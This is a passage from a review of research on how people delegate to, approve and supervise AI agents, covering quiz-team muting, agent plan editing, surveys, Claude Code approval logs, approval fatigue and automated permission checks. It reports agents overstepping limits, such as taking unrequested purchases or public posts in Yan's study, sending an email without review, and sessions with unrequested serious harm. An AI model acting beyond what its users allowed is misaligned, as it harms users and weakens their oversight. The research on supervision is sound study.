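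### When the person is better than the AI

Letting a person decide which of an AI's suggestions to follow helps when some of those suggestions are bad. In *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions*, Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that steers a guidewire through blood vessels, as doctors do when they remove a clot from a stroke patient's brain. Eleven experts and two students used it in a 3D-printed copy of a patient's vessels. They worked in six ways, from fully manual to fully autonomous, with advice, shared control and delegated control in between.

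Acting alone, the AI reached its target in 81% of attempts in simulation but only 23% in the printed vessels. Several arrangements in which a clinician worked with the AI and could step in succeeded 92% to 97% of the time.

It isn't clear that the AI contributed to those successes. Clinicians who steered the robot without the AI succeeded 95% of the time, and those who worked by hand always succeeded. But the clinicians did not object to delegation itself. Two of the AI arrangements best combined performance with acceptance, and one of these let clinicians hand over the steering for as long as they held down a button. They could take back control instantly, unlike users of the Delegate in the bargaining game.

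This result and the one from the bargaining game both agree with the calculation for squared error, in which handing the decision to the agent helps only if the agent is sufficiently better than the person. The bargaining AI was slightly better than people, and removing them had no clear effect. Removing the clinician made the results far worse with the steering AI, which was much worse than people.

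### Muting an AI teammate

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) let people watch AI agents succeed and fail, and studied both delegation and adoption choices by the same teams. They ran two quiz tournaments for 23 experienced players in nine teams. Each team knew the 16 available agents only by nickname and picked two as teammates. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, and their accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%.

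Matches alternated between two kinds of question. In a "tossup", a moderator read out clues that became gradually easier, and any player could buzz in with an answer. A correct answer earned 10 points, while a wrong one could lose the team 5 points and shut all its members out of the question. The AI teammates also buzzed in and answered by themselves, unless the team had muted them, which lasted for the rest of the game.

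A team that answered a tossup correctly got a three-part bonus question. For each part, the players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw an answer, a confidence score and an explanation from each AI teammate, and gave a final answer. Ordinary advice experiments follow the same steps. The decision about muting was different because teams had to make it before they heard the next question.

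Gor and colleagues count 387 delegation decisions and 1,440 adoption decisions. The 387 delegation decisions are all the recorded responses to tossups, whether or not the team had muted an AI. Teams muted an AI about 150 times.

An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team muted it. In one game, an AI buzzed in early and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and its team muted it immediately. Teams also muted AIs more often on topics the AIs were bad at, such as music and spatial reasoning.

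Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on, and captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect timing. That share is high, given that perfect timing would have required knowing the coming questions and how the AI would answer them. The estimate is rough, because nobody knows whether a human would have answered correctly if the AI had been muted. The ninth team had strong players and muted too much.

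Only 9% of mutings came at the ideal moment. Another 73% came too late, often after the AI had lost the team points, and 18% came too early, by an average of 9.8 questions. The paper also reports that the average muting came 3.4 questions too early, which can't be right. Even if every late muting was only one question late, the average would be about one question early.

The rules encouraged teams to mute the AI late, so the late mutings may not show that people trust an acting AI for too long. The AI was on by default, so a team that never thought about muting counted as having delegated. If teams had needed to switch the AI on, the same inattention would have looked like reluctance to delegate. Teams also couldn't reverse a muting within a game, so an uncertain team had a reason to wait for more evidence.

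Teams also gave up little control by leaving an AI on, because players could still buzz in first, and they answered 17.9% of tossups before any AI did. A preference for control therefore had little chance to affect the results.

### The same teams with the answers in view

On the bonus questions, the teams' own first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7% of the time. At least one of the three answers they had to choose from, their own or an AI's, was right 81.2% of the time. Teams therefore did about as well as if they had picked a right answer every time one was available. They could do slightly better than that because they sometimes worked out a right answer that was not among the three.

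Mistakes in either direction were rare. Teams whose first answer was right switched to an AI's wrong answer 1.7% of the time. When a team's first answer was wrong and an AI had the right one, the team failed to switch 3.9% of the time. But in the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, people switched to an AI's correct answer in only 34% of the cases where it differed from their own. The quiz teams had two advantages. About half the time they knew that they had no answer or weren't confident in it, and they could talk over what to answer.

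The teams therefore did better with suggestions they could see (practically all of the possible gain) than with muting (79%). However, the two standards differ, because perfect muting takes foresight about a whole series of questions, while a perfect bonus answer only requires recognizing the right one. The comparison shows how much easier the choice is once the answer is on the screen, not that people become careless when they delegate.

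Seeing the answers also led teams to make a kind of mistake that delegation can't cause. When one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other gave the right one, teams kept the wrong answer 64.5% of the time, though there were only 31 such cases. Confidence scores did little to help teams choose between answers, and teams that relied on them were right about half the time.

Muted AIs still made suggestions in the bonus rounds, so a team could stop an AI from acting but still use its knowledge and see whether it improved. Over the tournament, teams got better at telling which AI to believe. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% later.

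### Adding a chance to intervene

The review by Chugunova and Sele proposed that people accept an algorithm's support but resist giving up their authority to it. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested this idea on 292 people, most of them students in Zurich. The task was to predict how American high school students had ranked in a math test, using profiles that listed things like family background and favorite subject. Before each set of five profiles, participants chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person. They knew both were typically off by 15 to 20 percentiles. The model's and the person's estimates for any student were almost identical.

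For 108 participants, the estimate they received became their prediction. The other 184 found the estimate already filled in and could change it as much as they liked.

The first group chose the algorithm over the person 66% of the time, whereas most should have chosen the person if people resisted giving authority to algorithms. Being able to adjust the estimate raised this figure by 7 percentage points, so authority did matter, but much less than the original idea suggests. As in the experiments by Schaap and colleagues, nobody could choose to work alone, so the 66% doesn't measure how many would rather have kept the decision.

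Participants who could adjust the estimates changed 63% of them and on average made them slightly worse. Their predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for people who had delegated (p = .04). Yet they were more confident in their predictions (48 on a 100-point scale, compared with 41).

They were also less likely to change the worst estimates. They changed 60% of the estimates that were off by 26 percentiles or more, and 64% of the others. When they did change a bad estimate, they moved it by less than they moved the others. Sele and Chugunova conclude that people fail as an "emergency brake".

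That may be too harsh, because the participants had no more information than the model. Both would have underestimated a student whose profile looked average but who did brilliantly in the test. Participants also didn't see the true ranks during the experiment, so they couldn't learn where the model went wrong. The result fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which the right to overrule someone is of little use to a person with no information of their own. It doesn't show that people overlook mistakes they could have spotted. The quiz players often knew something the AIs didn't, and they spotted many of the AIs' mistakes.

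### Supervising an agent's plan and its actions

Agents often take many steps rather than giving a single number such as a percentile. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an agent on six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, approve or correct each action, do both or do neither. They didn't choose their group, so the experiment tests the value of supervision, not people's willingness to delegate.

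The table gives the share of correct results for three of the tasks and for all six together.

| Task | No involvement | Editing the plan | Approving actions | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchanging currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Setting an alarm (sound plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Planning a trip to Japan (sound plan) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

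The plan for exchanging currency combined two transactions in one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. A few people noticed and split the step. The plan for the alarm was correct, and people who edited it often made it wrong. The plan for the trip was fine, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only people who reviewed the agent's actions could catch this, and most of them missed it. Across all six tasks, the four groups did not differ significantly.

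Of the 124 participants who reviewed actions, 114 corrected the agent at least once, so most weren't simply clicking through, but they had trouble knowing when to correct it. In each of the three tasks that started with a flawed plan, no more than 27% of any group judged correctly whether to trust the plan. He et al. attribute this to how plausible the plans looked. Being involved took participants more effort and did not make their trust more accurate.

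It also made them less confident, whereas the people in Zurich who could adjust an estimate became more confident, possibly because people who type in a new percentile can't see whether it is better, while those following an agent step by step watch it fail.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far weaker than the models behind current agents. A better agent would write fewer flawed plans. If people kept editing at the same rate, they would repair fewer flawed plans and spoil more sound ones, which would weaken the case for letting them edit. The case for reviewing actions would depend on whether people could see the agent's remaining mistakes.

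### Which findings about advice reappear

People discount what an AI offers when they have already formed a view, whether or not the experiment is about advice. In the bargaining game, users of the Coach had to draft an offer before they heard from the AI, and only 30.5% of them changed it afterwards. They kept their first decision to accept or reject another player's offer 96% of the time. Some of their drafts may have needed no change, but most users of the Advisor submitted the offers it wrote without changing them. Among the quiz teams, those who were confident in a wrong answer failed to switch to an AI's right one 16.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for those who were unsure. An approval step should therefore meet less resistance than advice given to someone who has already decided, as the calorie experiments also suggested.

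People's tendency to rely more on better sources carries over well from advice to AI agents that act. Quiz teams muted the AIs that had been getting answers wrong. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people who believed more strongly that the AI would be right were much more likely to let it answer for them. General trust in automation also predicted delegation, but knowledge of AI did not. Belief that the AI would be right predicted delegation least strongly for questions about images, which people tended to hand over anyway.

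Algorithm appreciation reappears, at least when the alternative is another person, as the 66% in Zurich shows. Muting resembles algorithm aversion after a visible mistake, but the quiz teams had good reason to mute an AI that was losing them points, so it would be wrong to call that a bias.

The benefit of combining two opinions did not reappear in the Zurich experiment, where people made the model's estimates worse by adjusting them. They saw the same nine facts as the model, with its answer already filled in, so they had little independent judgment to add.

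None of these experiments tests whether a person's weight of advice predicts how readily they delegate. The bargaining game's design comes closest, because the same people drafted offers for the Coach to comment on and could hand turns to the Delegate. Zhu and colleagues report that people who trusted AI more before the game used it more in all three roles. The correlation was about 0.25, so trust accounted for about 6% of the variation in use. A direct test would measure each person's weight of advice on some questions, then let them delegate similar questions to the same AI.

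## What people say they would let an AI advise on or do

Surveys can describe the same task to the same person twice, once with an AI that advises and once with an AI that acts. They can also cover tasks that few researchers would hand to an AI for an experiment, such as apologizing to a friend or deciding on a child's surgery. But respondents have nothing at stake and may not do what they say they would.

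### Who should decide about a patient

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) described a boy with a spinal injury. An operation could save him from paralysis but had a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody could reach his parents. Of 100 people, 4 wanted a computer system to decide, 32 wanted a doctor to decide alone, and 64 wanted the doctor to decide after hearing the computer's recommendation.

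People were clearly more willing to accept the computer as an advisor than as the decision-maker. But the most popular option also gave the boy two opinions instead of one, and no option let the computer decide after hearing from the doctor. Bigman and Gray call this study relatively inconclusive.

In another of their experiments, participants read that the operation had succeeded, but they still found it less acceptable for the computer to have made the decision than for the doctor (2.71 against 3.43 on a five-point scale).

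A higher success rate sometimes made people more willing to choose the computer. When the doctor and the computer both had a success rate of 75%, only 7% of people chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. Other participants rated only one decision-maker, after reading that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. A higher success rate made no significant difference to their ratings. Whether people seem to object on principle or because they doubt the computer's accuracy can therefore depend on how researchers ask.

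People can also object to an AI that only advises. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) ran four studies with 2,604 people. They found that people distrust utilitarian moral advisors, which judge an act by the total good it does, and expect AI advisors to lean utilitarian.

### Advisors that share a person's reasons

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied more ordinary dilemmas. They gave 121 people in the US and UK a questionnaire about their values, then used each person's scores to build three AI advisors. Each of the eight dilemmas set two values against each other. In one, the person had to choose between their best friend Maya's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. Someone who valued caring for friends above success would have seen these replies:

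| Advisor | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices over all dilemmas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full match | Go to the party | Maya needs her friends there | 31% |
| Same decision only | Go to the party | Coping with both shows discipline and builds a reputation | 29% |
| Same reasons only | Stay home | Caring for Maya means not turning up exhausted | 40% |

Participants saw all three replies and picked the advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision. They most often picked the one that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advice to show them an alternative. Hearing an alternative does little harm, since the person can still go to the party.

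However, "opposite" here means opposite to what the questionnaire favored, which may not be what the person wanted to do. About 88% of participants put concern for others above personal success. In half of the dilemmas, the same-reasons advisor therefore told most of them to put themselves first and gave unselfish reasons. The preference for this advisor was stronger in those dilemmas. Someone tempted by a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics might like hearing that taking it would serve fairness. Ten of the people who liked this advisor best overall said it matched their own thinking, values or choices.

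### Letting the same advisors act

Participants then considered using the advisors for six new tasks: handling a conflict with someone close, answering a hostile comment, apologizing to a friend, dividing $1,000 among charities, choosing job applicants, and removing posts from a forum. For each, they said which advisor, if any, they would consult and which, if any, they would let act for them. They also chose whether to let an advisor draft replies to five friends who wanted advice. They never saw what the advisors would say or do in any of these tasks.

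| Role | Refused all three advisors | Lead of the full-match advisor over the same-reasons advisor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering a dilemma, with the replies in view | Not an option | −8.3 points |
| Consulting on a new task | 12% | +6.7 points |
| Drafting a reply for review | 27% | +8.9 points |
| Acting on the person's behalf | 38% | +1.6 points |

Across the three new roles combined, preference moved 12.9 points toward the full-match advisor (p = .001), although its lead was not statistically significant in any single role. This shift is consistent with people judging advisors and delegates by different standards. A seller might ask a friend who always says to hold out for more money, because that friend makes the seller think again, but would not want the same friend to handle the sale. Similarly, an AI that acts for someone carries out its own conclusion, even when that person would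 have reached a different one.

But the preference for the same-reasons advisor had already disappeared when people considered consulting an advisor about a new task, where the AI would still only advise. The shift was also smallest for acting, so it may have more to do with choosing an advisor before seeing its reply than with letting the AI act. People who can read a dissenting reply can judge its quality, but if they have to choose an advisor before seeing the reply, they may prefer one that usually agrees with them.

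The refusals are better evidence that people apply a separate standard to acting. The consulting and acting questions covered the same six tasks and the same advisors, yet people refused about three times as often when the AI would act. Both questions were on one screen, which may have encouraged people to answer them differently. Those who let an AI act chose each of the three advisors about a third of the time. Sharing a person's values apparently didn't make an AI more likely to be allowed to act, unless people had lost track of which advisor was which.

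The 38% refusal rate is also an average over people who answered very differently. Twenty-eight of the 121 participants would not let any advisor act on any of the six tasks, and they account for about three fifths of the refusals. The other 93 refused about 19% of the time. Many of them would apparently let an AI send an apology they had not read.

### How much of a task people want to hand over

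In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked how much of a task people would want an AI to do if it could do the whole task. They surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI, most of whom viewed it positively. The survey covered 45 uses in nine areas of life, and each person rated one randomly chosen use from each area.

Participants wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all), the average was highest for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37), and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51).

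Trust in the AI agent was the best predictor of how much automation people wanted. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with 0.47 points more desired automation, after adjusting for the other answers, the person's background and the task. People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for the task, expected to save money or wanted the AI to take the lead when working with a person. This last result explains little, because wanting the AI to lead is so close to wanting it to do more.

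People who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted less of it, but the effect was small. Moving from the lowest to the highest level of worry went with a drop of about 0.3 points in desired automation, while the same move in trust went with a rise of about 1.9. Privacy concern was highest for mental health and personal finance, but it had no detectable effect of its own.

These are correlations between answers people gave in one sitting. Someone who likes the idea of an AI booking their flights may rate it highly on both trust and automation without either rating causing the other.

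### Doing the work and having the final say

Wheeler and colleagues also asked participants who wanted at least some automation how the AI should do the task. They conclude that people often want an AI to do much of the work while a human keeps authority over important decisions. For example, one participant wanted an AI to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

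Their coding of the 2,156 usable answers supports this conclusion only modestly. In 48% of the answers, people asked the AI to do the task or take an action for them. Only 8.8% explicitly kept the right to review, approve, choose or overrule. But the question didn't mention approval, and some people may have taken it for granted, so the share who would want an approval step if offered one is probably well above 8.8%.

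*You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence on how much autonomy software developers would give AI. It classified 1,535 responses by the most autonomy each developer would accept for a task. The median response accepted an AI that produces the work but needs explicit approval before the work takes effect. Only 26% of responses accepted an AI that goes ahead without needing approval, including 10% that kept the option to veto.

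A person can hand over all the work on a task and still expect to decide whether to use the result. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people gave the AI the entire task more often in communication (25% of ratings) than in any other area. Some of them may have meant that the AI should write the whole message and leave them to press "send".

### Students who watched an agent act

In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on a computer, change files and send messages, for five tasks assigned by the researchers. Because the students didn't choose the tasks, their ratings show how they felt about handing over each one, not which ones they would have chosen to delegate. The table gives their average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

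| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Writing and sending an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Comparing three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Planning a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Checking that an assignment was ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

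When the researchers asked what had been most confusing or risky about the task, all 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them first. In the planning task, eight were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret". People accept that the agent did the job competently but regret that it acted without their permission. The students did not rate their regret, so the term is the researchers' interpretation of the students' comments.

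One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the message. The student had made the delegation choice but also wanted an adoption choice, because they did not see permission to send an email as approval of that particular email.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and visible to others, rather than when the stakes are high. They note that students trusted the agent more with the assignment than with the email, even though the assignment mattered more. But the agent only checked the assignment and left the student to submit it. The email was the only task that called for the agent to send anything, so students may have trusted the agent less with it because the agent was acting rather than advising. The difference could also reflect the order of the tasks, which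 was the same for everyone, or the email task's results, which students rated the least successful.

Other evidence does suggest that reversibility matters. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports, from interviews with software practitioners and a follow-up survey, that participants cared whether an action could be undone, whether it matched what they wanted and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

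Eighteen of the 20 students thought the agent was riskier than an ordinary chatbot, but 14 thought it was more capable, and none ruled out using it. Fifteen wanted better previews of its actions, and 13 wanted stronger requests for confirmation.

### From answers to behavior

The survey results seem to conflict on whether people would let an AI send messages they haven't seen. In the study by Park and colleagues, people let an AI write and send or post a personal message in 63% of their choices. The students, who had watched an agent send an email, strongly wanted it to ask first. The two groups were answering different questions, but people may also be more willing to agree to an unseen message before they have watched an AI send one. The students' email went only to a test account, and they might have objected more if a real professor had received it.

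Stated preferences can also make people look more cautious than they are. In the bargaining experiment by Zhu and colleagues, players said they preferred the Advisor but used the Delegate nearly as often. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) raises the same concern about delegation research in general, much of which relies on stated preferences that may not match what people decide in the moment.

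Surveys are more useful for finding out which standards people apply. They can show that someone wants to see an email before it goes out but doesn't mind an agent searching a folder, which could help a designer decide when an agent should stop and ask. But the answers don't show how carefully that person would read the email. Saying on a questionnaire that you want to approve an agent's actions takes none of the effort of approving them forty times a day. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that how closely they monitor an agent depends on time and fatigue, as well as on risk and trust.

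## Records of how people supervise deployed agents

Logs from agents in everyday use show how often people stop an action, which may differ from how often they say they would. The most detailed logs come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software on the user's computer. Until August 2026, users had to approve or refuse most actions that edited a file, ran a command or used the network, unless they changed the default settings. This gave them a role similar to the judge's in an advice experiment.

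### Approving actions and rejecting plans

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of an agent's requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

Someone asked to approve a command has usually not thought of one of their own, so there is no first estimate to measure from, as with the bicycle listing. A 97% approval rate therefore doesn't mean that users give the agent's judgment a weight of 0.97.

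Most requests are also harmless, so users are usually right to approve them. Suppose 3 requests in every 100 deserve a refusal. Someone who reads all 100 and refuses those three has an approval rate of 97%, as does someone who reads none and refuses three by accident. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably safe and routine, but still takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, which the rate alone can't show.

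The rejected plans show that people don't approve everything an agent proposes. They may reject some plans because they can understand them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval requests in real products show only a raw command on a single line, while plans and previews of changes give people much more information. Users may also be more likely to have their own opinion about what the agent should build than about which command it should run, which would fit the finding that people resist advice more when they already have a view.

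Reviewing a plan is therefore closer to a judge's task, but the log still records only approval or rejection. A user who likes most of a plan may reject it to get one step changed, which an advice experiment would count as a compromise. Frequent rejection also doesn't mean that people reject the right plans. In the experiment by He and colleagues, most people failed to recognize flawed plans, and some made sound ones worse.

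### Stopping a dangerous command

To test whether people read what they approve, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

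Testers stopped the dangerous command about 17% of the time when they met it early in a session, and about 5% of the time when they had already answered 50 or more requests. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people get so used to confirmation requests that they approve them without looking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity regard this fatigue as a core vulnerability.

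But fatigue explains only a small part of the result. Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the command, so keeping everyone that fresh would have raised the overall share who didn't approve it only from 13.6% to about 17%. Each tester also saw just one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who had answered 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start.

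The testers were also working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, and people may be more careful on their own projects. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 76.6% of 107 software practitioners said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skimmed them and 21% that they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers suggest that 13.6% may be too low for people protecting their own work, but people may also overestimate how carefully they read.

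### People who don't write software

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each action came with a plain-language description of what it would do.

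The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and approved 94.1% of the necessary ones. Thirty of them let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful, but only seven let it post publicly that they were traveling.

These figures make it possible to compare approval with advice taking, using the scores that Berger and colleagues used for advice:

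| Setting | Share of good proposals accepted | Share of bad proposals accepted | Discrimination | Reluctance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI advice that contradicts the person | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Approving everyday actions | 94.1% | 40.4% | 1.8 | −0.66 |

The people approving actions were better at telling good proposals from bad, although an unwanted purchase is probably easier to recognize than a wrong diagnosis. The difference in reluctance is more telling, since people taking advice leaned against the AI's answer, while people approving actions leaned toward letting the agent go ahead. For Claude Code, the scores can only be estimated, by combining the 97% approval rate of ordinary users with the 86.4% of testers who approved the dangerous command. That gives a discrimination score of about 0.8 and a reluctance score of about −1.5, an even stronger lean toward approval.

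Yan's results also show how much an approval rate depends on what the agent asks to do. People who had to review every action said yes about 73% of the time. With the same care, they would have said yes about 94% of the time if only one action in a hundred had been unrequested. They might have been less careful, though, because people who rarely see a bad request have less reason to look for one.

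Asking people less often did not make them more careful. Another group in Yan's experiment first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing whether the agent could always take them, could never take them or had to ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This group answered an average of 10.9 approval requests, while people who were asked about every action answered 18. But the group that set rules approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the other group.

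Setting the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The groups may also have differed, since Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later. A day of 18 actions is too short to produce the fatigue that might follow hundreds of requests.

### From approving each action to an automated check

Many Claude Code users had stopped approving each action before Anthropic changed the default. By June 2026, about half of the active users of its command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. About 62% of users had at some point turned off the permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off. These users made one decision to delegate instead of deciding whether to adopt each action the agent proposed.

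*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that the way users reviewed actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let actions go ahead automatically, and in 31 the approval request had not made clear what the command would do. The paper concludes that too many uninformative requests lead people to allow everything. We can't tell from these reports how often automatic approval causes trouble, because people don't usually report the times it works.

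On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made an automated check, which reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that the check would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, current versions of Claude Code start with the check on in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, whatever the plan. Users can still choose to approve actions themselves.

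Anthropic also supports the change with data from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose how to supervise each session, and Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, so the sessions with manual approval may have involved riskier work.

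Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when people let it work longer without interruption, so it has an interest in finding that its check is safer than review by its customers. The tester study is stronger evidence than the flagged sessions, since the check and the testers faced the same commands. The difference between 89% and 13.6% is also so large that more careful users would probably still have done worse than the check. Even so, Anthropic advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production systems.

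### What people still decide

A person who no longer approves individual actions still makes many decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, while the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do the work.

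A typical session had about four rounds, and each message from the user set off around ten actions. A user who reviewed only the result of each round would therefore review about four results rather than forty actions. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 52.3% of respondents said they checked the outcome after the agent had finished, and 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected it during the work. Checking afterwards suits software, where people can test a change and often undo it, but it would have been little use to the students whose agent had already emailed a professor.

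The agent can also hand a decision back to the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason, at 35% of its stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. In those cases the user sees the options and has to decide, which is close to receiving advice in the usual sense.

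Users who knew more about a task gave the agent more to do, although Yaniv found that students who knew more about a topic discounted advice more heavily. In sessions that Anthropic's classifier rated as expert, each message set off about 12 actions, compared with 5 in novice sessions. This may be because experts gave instructions precise enough for the agent to do more work before it needed the next one, rather than because they trusted it more.

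### Learning how reliable an agent is

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced Claude Code users several months before the default changed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and stopping.

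The rise in automatic approval is consistent with users learning that the agent is usually right. People give more weight to better advice when they have some indication of its quality, and programmers can often see whether the code works. Anthropic also suggests that users gradually come to trust the agent.

But the pace doesn't fit the advice experiments very well. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form an impression of an advisor quickly, whereas automatic approval increased gradually over hundreds of sessions. Users may need longer to learn about an agent that does many kinds of work. They may also just have grown tired of clicking, and the records would look the same either way. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, one practitioner complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds", which defeats the purpose of working faster.

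Anthropic acknowledges that the default further complicates the comparison, because everyone began with manual approval. People who had always wanted less of it would appear to gain trust once they found the setting to change it. The experienced users were also unusually active. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the February report had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent unreliable are unlikely to have used it that much.

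Experienced users interrupt the agent in 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, although greater trust alone should lead to fewer interruptions. Anthropic attributes the increase to a change in how people supervise. New users can stop a bad action when the agent asks for approval, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. The increase could instead come from experienced users setting longer tasks. If their turns contained twice as many actions, they would interrupt slightly less often per action than new users.

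Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than disagreement. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user had received enough help to carry on alone. Even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interrupting, and the logs don't record how many of those turns they were watching.

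Records from Anthropic's staff come closer to showing that people adjust their supervision to an agent's accuracy. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. They may have relied on the agent more because it had improved, or they may have had fewer mistakes to correct. These users also work for the company that makes the agent.

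These averages don't show whether an agent loses a good reputation more easily than it gains one, as Yaniv and Kleinberger found with advisors. Testing that would require following the same users before and after the agent makes a serious mistake.

### Robo-advisers that wait for an answer

Finance has a longer record of people approving a machine's proposals. In *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, Bianchi and Brière (2024) studied a robo-adviser, an automated service that recommends investments. A large French asset manager introduced it for employee savings plans in 2017. The service proposes a mix of funds and invests accordingly if the client accepts. If the client's investments later drift too far from that mix, it emails them a suggestion to log in and rebalance, but changes nothing unless they agree.

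Clients rebalanced after about 44% of these alerts. In months when they rebalanced, they followed the robo-adviser's recommendation about 85% of the time. If they did so equally often after alerts, roughly 37% of alerts led to the recommended trade. That is far below the 97% approval rate in Claude Code, and much of the difference may come from what happens when people do nothing.

| Request | If the person does nothing | Response |
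| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code: carry out one action | The agent waits | 97% approved |
| Claude Code: follow a plan | The agent waits | 61% not rejected |
| Robo-adviser: rebalance the savings | The savings stay as they are | 44% rebalanced |

A programmer using Claude Code has to answer its request to continue, and approving is the quickest way to do so. A saver can ignore the robo-adviser's email, which leaves the proposal unapproved. Inattention therefore raises the approval rate in Claude Code and lowers it for the robo-adviser, so neither rate measures how good people think the proposals are.

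When share prices were falling in late 2018 and early 2020, clients rebalanced after 22.5% of alerts, compared with 48% at other times. But those who did rebalance were about as likely as usual to follow the recommendation. An average weight of advice would have combined the decision to rebalance with the decision to follow the recommendation.

The alerts also came only about once a year, so clients had little chance to tire of them. Subscribers logged in about 0.3 more times a month than before, compared with an average of one. Approval fatigue may therefore depend on how often a system requests approval, although more than half of the alerts led to no rebalancing even though they were rare.

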